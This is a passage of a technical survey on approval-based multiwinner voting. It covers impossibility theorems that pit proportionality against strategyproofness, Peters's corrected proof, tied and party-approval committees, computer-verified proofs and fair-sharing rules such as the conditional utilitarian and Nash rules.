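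In the last row, the third voter approves a and d but has only a on the committee. If this voter hides a, the ballots become ab, c and d, which is the starting profile. By assumption, the rule elects acd there, so the voter gets both a and d. The rule could prevent this manipulation only by electing bcd instead, which contradicts the assumption.

A rule could satisfy the axioms at many of these profiles, but not at every profile in the cycle. Whenever a voter removes their only elected candidate from their ballot, proportionality gives a seat to the candidate who remains on it, and strategyproofness then requires the removed candidate to lose. After seven such changes, the ballots are the same as at the start, but the axioms require a different committee.

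AV fails at step 1. All four candidates have one approval, alphabetical tie-breaking elects abc, and the third voter's only approved candidate loses. PAV passes this step but fails at the next one. With ballots ab, ac and d, the committees abd and acd tie at 3.5 points, and alphabetical order favours abd. The second voter can then drop a from their ballot and get acd. A different tie-breaking order would only move PAV's failure elsewhere in the circle, because the contradiction applies to every rule.

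### From three voters to larger elections

Proving that no suitable rule exists for three voters, three seats and four candidates does not rule one out for larger elections, such as those with 300 voters. Peters therefore shows how to turn a suitable rule for a large election into one for a smaller election. If a large election had a suitable rule, repeating this process would eventually produce one for the three-voter election, which is impossible.

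He starts by reducing the number of candidates. A rule for m + 1 candidates can be used for m candidates by adding an extra candidate whom nobody approves. As long as at least k of the others have approvals, weak efficiency ensures that the extra candidate does not win, so the smaller rule returns a proper committee. It also inherits proportionality and strategyproofness from the larger rule. Repeating this step leaves exactly one more candidate than seats.

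The next step reduces the number of voters. Suppose a suitable rule exists for q × k voters, where q is a whole number. Copying each of k voters' ballots q times and then applying this rule gives a rule for k voters. Proportionality carries over because a single voter in the small election is a full quota, and so are that voter's q copies in the large one.

Strategyproofness takes more care, because a misreport by one voter in the small election corresponds to a misreport by all q copies in the large one. Peters lets the copies switch ballots one at a time. With only one more candidate than seats, each committee leaves out a single candidate. If the group's manipulation succeeds, the excluded candidate changes from one the voter approves to one the voter does not. A single copy's switch must have caused this change, so that copy has manipulated the larger rule.

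This argument would not work with more candidates, since a group could gain overall without any single switch counting as a gain. Suppose the voter approves abc, and the committee members the voter approves change from a to bc and then to ab. Under Peters's definition, a manipulation succeeds only if it keeps every earlier approved member and adds another. Neither change does this, but going directly from a to ab does. Peters therefore reduces the number of candidates before the number of voters.

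The last reduction removes one seat, one voter and one candidate at a time. To fill k seats with k voters, the smaller rule adds an extra candidate and an extra voter who approves only that candidate, then applies the rule for k + 1 seats. The lemma guarantees the extra candidate a seat, so removing that candidate leaves a committee of exactly k. A successful manipulation of the smaller rule would also work against the larger one, because the extra candidate is on the committee whether or not a voter manipulates.

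For example, suppose a suitable rule existed for twelve voters, four seats and seven candidates. Removing two candidates would give a rule for five candidates, and counting each of four voters three times would then give a rule for four voters. Removing one voter, one seat and one candidate would give a suitable rule for the small election, which the table shows is impossible.

### The gap in the original proof

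Peters originally claimed in 2018 that proportionality and strategyproofness were enough to produce the contradiction, without weak efficiency. Boas Kluiving, Adriaan de Vries and Pepijn Vrijbergen, at the University of Amsterdam, noticed that the first reduction did not work. Without weak efficiency, a rule for m + 1 candidates might elect the extra candidate even though nobody approves them. The resulting committee would include someone who is not a candidate in the smaller election.

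Replacing the extra candidate with a real one could itself give voters a reason to misreport, because their ballots might affect which replacement is chosen. In *Erratum to "Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections"*, Peters (2020) acknowledged that he did not know how to close the gap under the original axioms. He instead added weak efficiency as an axiom, which rules out the problem directly, as he had already done in his 2019 doctoral thesis.

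The correction weakens the theorem only slightly. If there is exactly one more candidate than seats, the proof does not need the faulty reduction, and the original theorem holds without weak efficiency. With more candidates, a rule could satisfy the original theorem's conditions only by sometimes electing a candidate whom no voter approves while passing over one with support. Few people would want such a rule even if it were strategyproof. SAT solver results indicate that no such rule exists in small cases, but Peters could not find a proof for larger ones.

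In 2023, Peters outlined another possible repair, which allows a rule to leave seats empty. If the larger rule elects the extra candidate, the smaller rule can leave that seat vacant. This version requires full justified representation instead of the weaker proportionality axiom. In return, it needs strategyproofness only against manipulations by voters who had no approved member beforehand and manipulations after which every candidate the voter approves has a seat. Peters gives only a short outline of the proof, so the version with weak efficiency remains the one to rely on.

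The mistake was in a step written by hand, which the paper describes as the simplest of the three. The part that began as a computer search remains valid. In November 2024, Peters also withdrew his claim that adding approvals never helps a voter under PAV.

### Committees of one or two

The theorem applies to committees with at least three seats. For smaller committees, some rules can be both proportional and strategyproof. With one seat, the quota is the entire electorate, so proportionality requires only that a candidate wins if every voter approves only that candidate. AV meets this requirement and is also strategyproof.

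With two seats and an odd number of voters, AV even satisfies justified representation. A group of at least half the voters is then a strict majority. If its members all approve a common candidate, more than half the voters approve that candidate, so more than half also approve the candidate who comes first under AV. Any two majorities have a voter in common, so at least one member of the group approves the first-place candidate.

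This argument fails when the number of voters is even, because two halves of the electorate need not overlap. Suppose two voters approve a and b, and two approve only c. All three candidates have two approvals, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects a and b. The two supporters of c form a full quota, so AV violates even the weakest proportionality axiom.

For two seats, the solver finds rules that satisfy proportionality and strategyproofness in the weak senses of the theorem, at least for small numbers of voters and candidates. But Peters shows that slightly stronger axioms are incompatible even for two seats. If the number of voters is even and there are at least four candidates, no weakly efficient rule satisfies both justified representation on party lists and superset-strategyproofness.

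Peters also obtained this proof by computer, but it is harder to inspect because he omits the details, citing its length and many case distinctions. The proof starts from two ballots of ab and two of cd. Duddy had proved a related impossibility for two seats and three candidates in 2014, using a different notion of representation and allowing lotteries over committees.

### When the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats

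The most important restriction for practical elections is that k must divide n. With three seats, the theorem covers 99 and 102 voters, but not 100 or 101. The restriction matters in small elections, because Peters's solver found proportional and strategyproof rules for some numbers of voters that are not multiples of k, although he knew of no short description of them. Kluiving and colleagues likewise found that a rule exists for four voters, four candidates and three seats under their own axioms, which include a stronger efficiency requirement but allow ties.

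Kluiving and colleagues suggest that this happens because the proportionality axiom is weakest when the number of voters is just above a multiple of k. With three voters and three seats, a single voter can claim a seat. With four voters, the quota is 4/3, so it takes two voters, or half the electorate, to claim one. The rule therefore has to guarantee far fewer seats.

This effect becomes much smaller in large elections. With 100 voters and three seats, a group needs 34 members, only slightly more than a third. Such a small change seems unlikely to allow a strategyproof rule in every large electorate, and Peters also suspects that the impossibility holds once there are enough voters and candidates. But the existing proof does not show this. With ten voters and three seats, one could fix one voter's ballot and try to apply the theorem to the other nine. The rule would then need to guarantee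 a seat to a group of three, but the quota for ten voters is 10/3, which protects only groups of four or more.

Using the Droop quota solves this problem. Under Peters's version of the axiom, c must win if strictly more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only c, whatever ballots the other voters submit. In the election with ten voters, this threshold is 2.5, so three voters are enough. The smaller quota is a reasonable requirement, since PAV satisfies it by the swap argument in the first section.

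Peters replaces the original axiom with this one and shows that no weakly efficient and strategyproof rule satisfies it when k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and there are at least k² voters. For three seats, the result applies to every electorate of nine or more voters.

The proof sets aside as few voters as possible to make the rest a multiple of k. Write n = qk + r, where r is the remainder and therefore smaller than k. Fix the ballots of r voters and treat the rule as one for the remaining qk. In that smaller election, a group of q voters is a full quota and must be able to claim a seat. Since n is at least k², q is at least k and therefore larger than r. It follows that

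n = qk + r < qk + q = q(k + 1),

so q is greater than n/(k + 1). The Droop version of the axiom therefore protects the group in the full election, and the rule for qk voters satisfies the original proportionality axiom. It is also strategyproof, because anyone who could manipulate it could manipulate the full rule in the same way. The main theorem shows that such a rule cannot exist.

Whether the impossibility holds for all sufficiently large electorates under the ordinary quota appears to remain open. Peters listed the question as open in the November 2024 revision of his paper, and later theorems on related problems do not settle it. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) studies a model in which voters approve parties that can fill several seats, but its impossibility theorems require the number of voters to be a multiple of 2k. They also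 assume that a rule treats all voters alike, which Peters does not assume.

Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, prove an impossibility without any divisibility condition. They replace proportionality with unanimity, a minimal efficiency requirement, and their result holds whenever there are at least two more candidates than seats. But they require rules to resist manipulation by groups of voters acting together, which is much stronger than requiring resistance to one voter who drops an approval.

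A positive answer for some large electorates would be mathematically interesting but of limited practical use because, as Kluiving and colleagues point out, the designer of a voting rule usually cannot control exactly how many people vote. A rule that was strategyproof with 100 voters could become manipulable with 102. It may be more promising to consider only the kinds of ballots that voters are likely to cast. Peters, using a solver, found no such impossibility in small elections where the candidates lie along a line and each voter approves a consecutive group of them.

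## Allowing ties, or several seats for one party

Besides limiting the ballots, one can try to avoid the impossibility by changing the form of the outcome. Peters's theorem assumes that a rule returns exactly one committee and that each candidate holds at most one seat. His proof starts from the ballots ab, c and d, where a rule must choose between acd and bcd although a and b have the same support. A rule that declared a tie between these committees would not have to choose, so the proof's steps toward a contradiction could not begin.

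### Comparing sets of tied committees

In experiments reported in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, Janeczko and Faliszewski found that ties are quite frequent in approval elections of moderate size. Kluiving and colleagues study rules that may return several tied committees and leave the final choice open. To decide whether misreporting would help, a voter must then compare two sets of committees, and there are several reasonable ways to do so.

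They assume that voters are cautious. A cautious voter judges a committee by how many of its members the voter approves. The voter prefers a new set of committees to the old one only if every committee in the new set is at least as good as every committee in the old set, and at least one new committee is better than one of the old ones. Suppose honest voting leads to a tie in which a voter gets either one or two approved members. A lie that guarantees two is a gain, but a lie that leads to a tie between one and three is not, because the voter could end up with one instead of two.

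This is a very weak form of strategyproofness, since it only rules out lies that involve no risk. In single-winner elections with ranked ballots, some rules satisfy it when ties are allowed, so it was reasonable to hope that some committee rules would too.

### The theorem for tied committees

The hope fails under the same size conditions as in Peters's theorem. For k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and n divisible by k, Kluiving and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies all three of these axioms, even if it may return ties:

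1. Minimal proportionality: every committee in the tie satisfies Peters's axiom for single-candidate parties.
2. Pareto efficiency: the rule never returns a committee if another would give some voter more approved members and no voter fewer.
3. Strategyproofness for cautious voters: no voter can obtain a set of committees that they prefer in the cautious sense.

The three-profile proof for three voters, three seats and four candidates relies on Peters's lemma about overlapping ballots, which also holds for cautious voters.

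| Ballots | Committees that can win | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| cd, acd, bcd | acd, bcd or both | Efficiency requires c and d |
| cd, a, bcd | acd | Efficiency requires c and d, and the lemma requires a |
| cd, acd, b | bcd | Efficiency requires c and d, and the lemma requires b |

If bcd were among the winners in the first profile, the voter who approves acd might get only two approved members. By reporting only a, this voter would turn the profile into the second one and get all three for certain. A strategyproof rule therefore cannot return bcd. By the same argument for the voter who approves bcd, it cannot return acd either, which leaves no committee, although a rule must return at least one.

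The lie is ordinary free-riding. It succeeds under PAV, which returns a tie between acd and bcd when everyone is honest but only acd after the lie. Under AV the same two committees tie before and after the lie, so the voter gains nothing. But AV violates the lemma's guarantee, because the voter who reports only a makes up a full quota alone and one of the tied committees leaves a out.

Kluiving and colleagues extend the result to larger elections with the same three reductions that Peters used. When they copy voters, there is again only one more candidate than seats, so a committee either contains everyone a voter approves or misses exactly one. A cautious voter prefers a tie containing only complete committees, those with everyone the voter approves, to any mixed tie, which contains both kinds. The voter also prefers any mixed tie to one containing only incomplete committees, but cannot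 rank mixed ties against each other. A series of changes therefore cannot benefit the voter if no single change does.

### The cost of covering ties

For rules that always return one committee, this theorem adds nothing to Peters's. Pareto efficiency implies his weak efficiency, and every gain under his definition is also a gain for a voter who counts approved members. The new theorem covers ties but needs stronger assumptions. Endriss (2020), in *Proportionality, Strategyproofness and Efficiency in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, notes that Peters's efficiency axiom is weaker and that Peters's theorem also holds for voters who compare committees by supersets.

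Endriss notes that Phragmén's sequential rule violates Pareto efficiency. If only weak efficiency is required, a suitable rule exists for three voters, three seats and four candidates. Kluiving and colleagues describe one that finds the largest group of voters who together approve no more candidates than the group has members, then returns every committee containing all the candidates that group approves. They report that this rule is minimally proportional, weakly efficient and strategyproof for cautious voters, though weak efficiency holds only if every voter approves someone.

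An example from Peters's proof shows how the rule avoids the contradiction. With the ballots ab, ac and d, only the third voter forms a group of the required kind, so the three committees that contain d tie. If the second voter leaves out a, the ballots become ab, c and d, which removes abd from the tie and leaves acd and bcd. A cautious voter does not count this as a gain, because acd could have won without the lie, and bcd, which has only one member the voter approves, could still win.

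Someone must eventually choose one committee, so this protection holds only for voters who ignore how the tie will be broken. If a fair lottery breaks it, the second voter can raise their chance of getting both a and c from 1/3 to 1/2 by hiding their approval of a, and still always gets at least one approved member. If a fixed order breaks it, the whole procedure always returns a single committee, so Peters's theorem applies again.

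The solver also finds a rule for the same small election if voters count a change of committee as a gain only when they keep every approved member they had and get another. The proof above then fails at its first profile, because Pareto efficiency no longer excludes abc. Replacing abc with acd would give the voter who approves bcd the pair cd instead of bc, and neither pair contains the other.

Voters may also be optimists, who compare sets of tied committees by the best committee in each, or pessimists, who compare them by the worst. For three voters, three seats and four candidates, the solver finds a proportional, efficient and strategyproof rule if all voters are optimists. At the first profile in the table, for example, a tie between acd and bcd gives every optimist their best outcome. Such a rule also exists if all voters are pessimists, but Kluiving and colleagues call this result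 very brittle. No such rule exists for pessimists if the proportionality axiom also applies to overlapping ballots, as in the lemma. No proportional and efficient rule is strategyproof for both optimists and pessimists, since it would then also be strategyproof for cautious voters.

### Several seats for one party

In party-approval elections, voters approve parties instead of individual candidates, and a party can hold any number of seats. For example, the committee aab gives two seats to party a and one to party b. The model describes a parliamentary election in which voters may support more than one party.

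*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* explains that party-approval elections looked promising because they lie between two models in which proportionality and strategyproofness are compatible. In the first, each voter may approve only one party, so the problem is the ordinary division of seats among parties. In the second, voters may approve several parties, but the outcome is a probability distribution over parties instead of a list of seats.

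Repeated seats also make proportionality easier to achieve. A group that agrees on only one party can receive its whole share of seats through that party, whereas a single candidate can fill only one seat. Earlier work had shown that party-approval elections always have a committee in the core.

But letting a party win several seats does not remove the incentive to free-ride. Suppose nine voters fill three seats, and their ballots are a, a, ab, b, c, c, d, d and d. If everyone is honest, PAV gives one seat each to a, c and d, with a score of 8. If the voter who approves a and b reports only b, the committees abd, acd and bcd tie at 7, and alphabetical tie-breaking selects abd. That voter now gets two seats they approve of instead of one.

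The paper proves that this kind of problem affects every rule that treats all voters alike, a property known as anonymity. Its notion of strategyproofness is the cardinality version, applied to the total number of seats held by parties the voter approves. It combines this with one of two axioms:

- Weak representation: a party gets at least one seat if at least n/k voters approve it and no other party.
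- Weak proportional representation: a party gets at least ℓ seats if at least ℓ × n/k voters approve it and no other party.

The first theorem shows that anonymity, strategyproofness and weak representation are incompatible if k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1 and 2k divides n, where m is now the number of parties. Parliaments rarely have more parties than seats, but the condition m ≥ k + 1 is necessary. With five parties and 100 seats, a rule could ignore the ballots, give each party one seat and give the other 95 to the party that comes first alphabetically. This rule would satisfy weak representation, and nobody could manipulate it.

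Weak proportional representation excludes such rules, because a party must get half the seats if half the voters support only that party. The second theorem shows that anonymity, strategyproofness and weak proportional representation are incompatible if k ≥ 3, m ≥ 4 and 2k divides n. It therefore applies to a 100-seat parliament with only four parties if the number of voters is a multiple of 200.

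The divisibility condition is mainly technical. Under many rules, including all Thiele rules, adding voters who approve every party does not change the committee. For these rules, the first theorem extends to every electorate of at least 2k voters. The paper also conjectures that the result holds without anonymity, but does not prove it.

### A proof too long to read

Both theorems start from an election with three seats, four parties and six voters. There are about 6.2 × 10^14,819,544 possible rules for it. To make the problem manageable for a SAT solver, the paper uses anonymity to ignore the order of the ballots. It also leaves out profiles in which a voter approves every party, a party has more than four supporters, or the voters cast more than eleven approvals in total. Leaving out profiles is safe in an impossibility proof, because a rule that worked for all profiles would also work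 for the remaining ones.

The resulting formula has 21,418,593 constraints, and the solver shows in less than a minute that they contradict each other. The first step can be checked by hand. Suppose the ballots are a, b, ab, c, d and cd, so the quota is two voters. If neither a nor b had a seat, the voter who approves both could report only a. Two voters would then approve only a, so weak representation would require a to get a seat. The voter would gain by lying, so a strategyproof rule must give a seat to a or b. For the same reason, it must give one to c or d. Up to renaming the parties, this leaves only the committees aac and abc, and the solver shows that neither can be part of a suitable rule.

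The rest of the argument is far too long to follow in this way. The smallest contradictory set found in the paper contains more than 20,000 constraints about 635 profiles. According to the paper, this was the largest computer proof in social choice theory at the time, ahead of one with 386 profiles. Adding Pareto efficiency as an axiom made it possible to extract a readable proof, but that proof takes eleven pages and its result is weaker because of the added axiom.

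Errors could enter a proof like this when a script translates the axioms into constraints, when the solver looks for a contradiction, or when people extend the result from the small election to larger ones by hand. In *The Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Representation in Party-Approval Multi-Winner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2025) therefore formalize the whole proof in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL.

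The formal proof guards against all of these. It states the axioms as general definitions, and Isabelle proves that every constraint follows from them. Isabelle uses the solver's record of its reasoning only as a guide and repeats each step itself. Proving the constraints takes about 8 seconds on a 2021 desktop, and repeating the solver's proof takes another 30. Isabelle also checks the arguments that extend the result to more voters, parties and seats, where Peters's original proof had its gap.

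A reader must still trust the small core of Isabelle that accepts basic logical inferences, and must check that the formal definitions express the intended axioms, which is feasible because the definitions are short. The verification does not show that the axioms are reasonable requirements for an election, and it covers only the two impossibility theorems, not the paper's claims about rules that exist.

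The extension to more parties also avoids the problem that forced Peters to add weak efficiency. To turn a rule for five parties into one for four, the proof treats two of the five as copies of one party. Anyone who approves that party approves both copies, and the party receives the seats of both. This would not work in Peters's model, where a candidate can fill only one seat, so electing both copies would leave the committee one member short.

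### Rules that survive

The weaker goal of protecting only voters with no approved party on the committee is one exception. Another is the case of two seats, where a variant of AV satisfies all the axioms of both theorems. When several parties have exactly the same supporters, this variant first removes all but one of them. It then gives both seats to the party with the most approvals, unless two or more parties tie for the most with exactly n/2 approvals each. In that case, the first two of these parties in a fixed order get one seat each.

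The removal step protects groups that are just large enough for a seat. Suppose two voters approve a, two approve b and c, and the fixed order is b, c, a. All three parties have two approvals, so without the removal step b and c would win and a's supporters would get nothing. Because b and c have the same supporters, the rule removes c and elects a and b.

Another rule works when the number of seats k is a multiple of the number of voters n. Each voter fills k/n seats with parties they approve. Nobody can affect anyone else's seats, so there is no reason to lie, and a group's share of the seats matches its size. This does not contradict the theorems, which require at least twice as many voters as seats. Peters's impossibility, however, holds even for three voters and three seats. In his setting, two voters who want the same candidate cannot both use their seat to elect that candidate. Letting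 a party win several seats removes this conflict, but the rule is of little use in a public election, where voters far outnumber seats.

The most informative exception uses a narrower definition of a gain. Under superset-strategyproofness, a voter gains only by keeping every approved seat they had and winning another. For three seats, four parties and six voters, the paper's solver found a rule that satisfies this version together with anonymity and weak representation. The researchers could not find a simple description of the rule and regard it as merely technical.

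| Outcome | Representation | What counts as a gain | Other axioms | Sizes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One committee | Single-candidate parties | A superset of approved members, after dropping approvals | Weak efficiency | k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1, k divides n |
| Tied committees | Single-candidate parties | More approved members, judged cautiously | Pareto efficiency | k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1, k divides n |
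| Several seats per party | Weak representation | More approved seats | Anonymity | k ≥ 3, m ≥ k + 1, 2k divides n |
| Several seats per party | Weak proportional representation | More approved seats | Anonymity | k ≥ 3, m ≥ 4, 2k divides n |

The representation axioms in all four theorems are already so weak that weakening them further would achieve little. What counts as a gain for a voter who misreports matters much more. With one committee and one seat per candidate, the conflict appears even if voters never give up one approved member for two other approved members. In the smallest elections with ties or repeated seats, the conflict disappears once such exchanges no longer count as gains. For tied committees, weakening the efficiency axiom is also enough to remove it.

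Whether these exchanges should count depends on the voters. If they regard all approved parties as equally good, the party-approval theorems apply in full. Even if they have a strong favourite, the solver's results are only limited reassurance. Although an impossibility for a small election often extends to larger ones, a rule that works for six voters may have no counterpart for six hundred. Neither paper extends its superset result beyond the smallest case.

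## Dividing shares or probabilities instead of seats

A seat can't be split between parties, even when a party can hold several seats. The conflict largely disappears when the outcome can be any division of one unit of money, time or probability among the candidates. This includes the probabilities of a trained model's possible responses. Voters still submit approval ballots, and each voter cares only about the total share of the candidates they approve. If a gets 0.5, b gets 0.3 and c gets 0.2, the total for a voter who approves a and b is 0.8.

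*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives examples such as a club that varies its weekly meeting time so that every member can sometimes attend, and a city that divides funds between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall. Counting total shares suits the club, because members mainly care how many meetings they can attend. It suits the city less well. A resident who approves both the library and the sports centre may want some money for each, but the model treats that resident as indifferent between an even split and giving everything to one of them.

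AV's counterpart here is the utilitarian rule, which gives the whole unit to the candidate with the most approvals, or divides it equally among those tied for first place. *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) reports that this rule is strategyproof and efficient. A division is efficient if no other division gives some voter a larger total without giving another voter a smaller one. But like AV, the utilitarian rule can leave a large minority with nothing.

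### The conditional utilitarian rule

Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, introduced a rule that protects minorities by reserving an equal part of the unit for each voter. Aziz and colleagues later named it the conditional utilitarian rule. It has three steps:

1. Count each candidate's approvals.
2. Assign 1/n of the unit to each of the n voters.
3. Give each voter's 1/n to the candidate on that voter's own ballot who has the most approvals, or split it equally if several tie.

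Suppose the ballots are ab, ab, ac and d. Candidate a has three approvals, b has two, and c and d have one each. The first three voters' quarters all go to a and the last voter's goes to d, so a gets 3/4 and d gets 1/4. The utilitarian rule would give everything to a.

Free-riding on a's popularity doesn't work here. If the third voter reports only c, that voter's quarter goes to c. But a and b now have two approvals each, so the rule splits the first two voters' quarters equally between a and b, and a's share falls to 1/4. The third voter's total drops from 3/4 to 1/2. If the first voter reports only b instead, a and b get 3/8 each and the first voter's total stays at 3/4.

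Unlike PAV, the conditional utilitarian rule gives no extra weight to voters who appear poorly represented. A voter's ballot affects which candidates receive other voters' parts of the unit only by changing the approval counts, and an honest ballot always changes those counts in the way that is best for the voter.

To see why, call the candidates that a voter truly approves good and all others bad. An honest ballot sends the voter's own 1/n entirely to good candidates. For any other voter's 1/n, compare the most popular good and bad candidates on that other voter's ballot, leaving out the first voter's approvals:

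- If the good candidate is level or ahead, an honest approval puts it strictly ahead, and the whole 1/n goes to good candidates.
- If the good candidate is exactly one approval behind, an honest ballot creates a tie. It brings as many good candidates as possible into the tie, so their part of the 1/n is as large as it can be.
- If the good candidate is further behind, no ballot can help it.

The rule is therefore strategyproof against every misreport, including false approvals.

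The guarantee for groups follows from the third step. Each voter's 1/n goes to candidates they approve, so the candidates approved by at least one member of a group of s voters together receive at least s/n. If all s voters cast the same ballot, the candidates on that ballot together receive at least s/n. Groups don't need to reach a quota, so even a single voter's approved candidates are guaranteed at least 1/n.

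Like proportional justified representation, this guarantee counts candidates whom anyone in the group approves, so individual members may still do badly. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, five of ten voters each approve candidate a and three of the candidates b1 to b5. The other five each approve a different b candidate and three of the candidates c1 to c5. The approvals are spread evenly, so a has five supporters, each b candidate has four and each c candidate has three.

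The first five voters' tenths all go to a. Each of the other five voters' tenths goes to the b candidate on their ballot, who has one more supporter than any c candidate. For each of these five voters, the candidates they approve receive only 1/10 in total. But three of the five, who make up 3/10 of the electorate, support each c candidate.

The Nash rule, which maximises the product of all voters' totals, gives stronger protection. In any group of s voters who share an approved candidate, the average total is at least s/n. The rule is also efficient and satisfies a version of the core in which a group of s voters controls s/n of the unit when it objects to a division.

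However, the Nash rule is not strategyproof. With ballots ab, ac, b and c, it gives half the unit to b and half to c. If the first voter reports only a, the division becomes 3/8 for a, 1/4 for b and 3/8 for c, which raises that voter's total from 1/2 to 5/8. The first voter still benefits from b's share, which the rule now gives because of the voter who approves only b. No lie can more than double a voter's total under this rule, but that is still a large possible gain.

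### The cost in efficiency

The conditional utilitarian rule avoids this kind of manipulation but sometimes wastes part of the unit. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) compares the three rules on an example with five ballots, which are a, ac, ad, bc and bd after relabelling the candidates.

| Division | Total for voter a | Total for voters ac and ad | Total for voters bc and bd |
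|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: all to a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian: a 0.6, b 0.2, c 0.1, d 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Nash: a 0.6, b 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| An improvement on the conditional rule: a 0.7, b 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The conditional rule gives c and d 0.1 each because they tie with b on the last two ballots. Moving c's share to a and d's share to b makes the first voter better off and leaves everyone else's total unchanged.

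This improvement is possible only if part of some voter's 1/n goes to a candidate that voter doesn't approve. The three voters who approve a control only 0.6 together, so the other 0.1 of a's share would have to come from the bc and bd voters. No division that respects each voter's control over 1/n can improve on the conditional utilitarian rule in this way, as Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) point out in a later presentation of the same work. Such a division would have a higher sum of totals, but the rule already maximises that sum among the divisions that respect this control.

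The loss can be much larger with many voters. Aziz and colleagues' ten-voter construction also works with 1,000 voters. Each of the first 100 approves a and 90 of the 900 b candidates, and each of the other 900 approves one b candidate and ten of the 900 c candidates. The conditional rule gives each voter in the first group a total of 0.19 and each voter in the second group 0.001. Giving two thirds of the unit to a and dividing the rest equally among the c candidates would raise these totals to about 0.667 and 0.0037, at least three and a half times as much for every voter.

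This is close to the worst possible case for 1,000 voters, since the paper's general bound implies that no alternative could give everyone more than about 3.7 times as much. The worst-case factor grows roughly with the cube root of the number of voters. The rule does much better with few voters, and the paper's simulations found consistently low inefficiency. With at most four voters, there is no inefficiency. This follows from a result of Duddy's, which *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) proves in a different way.

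The older random priority rule is less efficient than the conditional rule. It puts the voters in a random order, and each voter narrows the remaining candidates to those they approve, skipping anyone who approves none of them. The rule is also strategyproof and guarantees groups of identical voters their share. But in the five-voter example, candidate a gets only 7/15, compared with 3/5 under the conditional rule, and c and d get 1/6 each. Aziz and colleagues prove that the sum of voters' totals is never higher under random priority than under the conditional rule.

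### Why no rule can have all three properties

Each rule in the table lacks one of three properties: efficiency, strategyproofness, or a guaranteed share for every voter. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved in 2005 that no rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing each voter a share of 1/n. The theorem requires at least five voters and 17 candidates. In the working-paper version, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) conjectured that the conflict remains even if each voter is guaranteed only a positive share, however small.

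Brandl and colleagues show that five voters and four candidates are enough to prove this for rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. The proof starts with the ballots a, ac, ad, bc and ab. Swapping b and c changes only which voter casts which ballot, so b and c must get equal shares. The bc voter's candidates must get a positive total, so both shares are positive. The ab voter's candidates therefore get less than the whole unit, because c gets some of it.

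Now suppose the ab voter reports bd. The ballots then match those in the table, where c and d are interchangeable and must get equal shares. If those shares were positive, moving c's share to a and d's to b would help the first voter and hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore divide the whole unit between a and b. The ab voter truly approves both, so she gains by lying.

In 2021, Brandt and colleagues proved the conjecture without assuming that the rule treats all voters alike or all candidates alike. With at least four candidates and at least six voters, no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees every voter a positive total.

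They found the proof with a SAT solver, which requires a finite problem. Shares can take infinitely many values, so they tracked only which candidates get a positive share. This is enough to determine whether a division is efficient and whether every voter has a positive total. To express strategyproofness in the same terms, they counted a lie as successful only if it raised a voter's total from zero to a positive amount, or from less than the whole unit to all of it. This condition is weaker than full strategyproofness, which makes the impossibility stronger.

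The theorem leaves open which property to give up. A club or a city that wants honest ballots may find some inefficiency acceptable, especially if there are few voters. It has much better options here than in committee elections.

Aziz and colleagues also showed how to keep efficiency if an organiser can exclude voters from options they claim to dislike. The egalitarian rule first makes the smallest voter total as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. With ballots ab, b and c, it divides the unit equally between b and c. If the first voter hides b, all three candidates get a third, and the voter's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A club could prevent this gain by turning members away from meetings they said they could not attend. The first voter would then get only the third that goes to a.

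With such exclusions, no voter can gain by lying under the egalitarian rule, and every voter still has a total of at least 1/n. The rule protects individuals well, but it is not proportional because it ignores the size of groups. If 99 voters approve only a and one approves only b, it gives each candidate half the unit. The Nash rule takes group size into account, but voters can manipulate it even with exclusions.

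### From shares back to distinct seats

Shares are hard to convert into committee seats. With the ballots ab, ab, ac and d, the conditional rule gives a 3/4 of the unit, or 2.25 of three seats, but a single candidate can fill only one. A proportional rule must therefore use the other approvals of a's supporters to decide who gets the rest, which restores the incentive to hide support for a. A party can hold several seats, but party shares still have to be rounded.

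A rule can also draw the committee by lottery. With three candidates and two seats, there are three possible committees, and one can apply the conditional rule to these instead of to candidates. A voter who approves bc wants the committee bc, while a voter who approves only a is equally happy with ab and ac. The lottery is then strategyproof and efficient, but it offers minorities only a chance of representation. If the ballots are a, bc and bc, it elects bc with probability 2/3, and the first voter then gets no candidate they approve.

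Duddy's 2014 theorem shows that this problem is hard to avoid. His result covers lotteries, but Peters restates it for rules that return a single committee. For three candidates and two seats, the following properties are incompatible:

1. Representation: for some number v, a group of v voters who approve only one candidate can prevent v + 1 voters who approve the other two from taking both seats.
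2. Pareto consistency: if all of x's supporters also approve y, and y has additional supporters, then x does not win a seat while y loses.
3. Strategyproofness: a voter who approves two candidates cannot get both elected by hiding one of them if an honest ballot would not have elected both.

The representation requirement is demanding because it applies to a group of v out of 2v + 1 voters, which is smaller than the two-seat quota of half the electorate. Peters notes that even extended justified representation does not imply the requirement. This helps explain why Duddy's conflict already appears with two seats, where AV is both strategyproof and proportional in the usual sense if the number of voters is odd.

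The smallest case, with v = 1, shows why a lottery doesn't help if the minority's seat must be certain. With ballots a, bc and bc, candidate a must win, so the committee bc has probability zero. If the second voter reports only b, strategyproofness keeps this probability at zero, and it stays there when the third voter then reports only c, which makes the ballots a, b and c. The same argument rules out the committee ac if the ballots start as ac, b and ac, and the committee ab if they start as ab, ab and c. All three possible committees must then have probability zero at the ballots a, b and c, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

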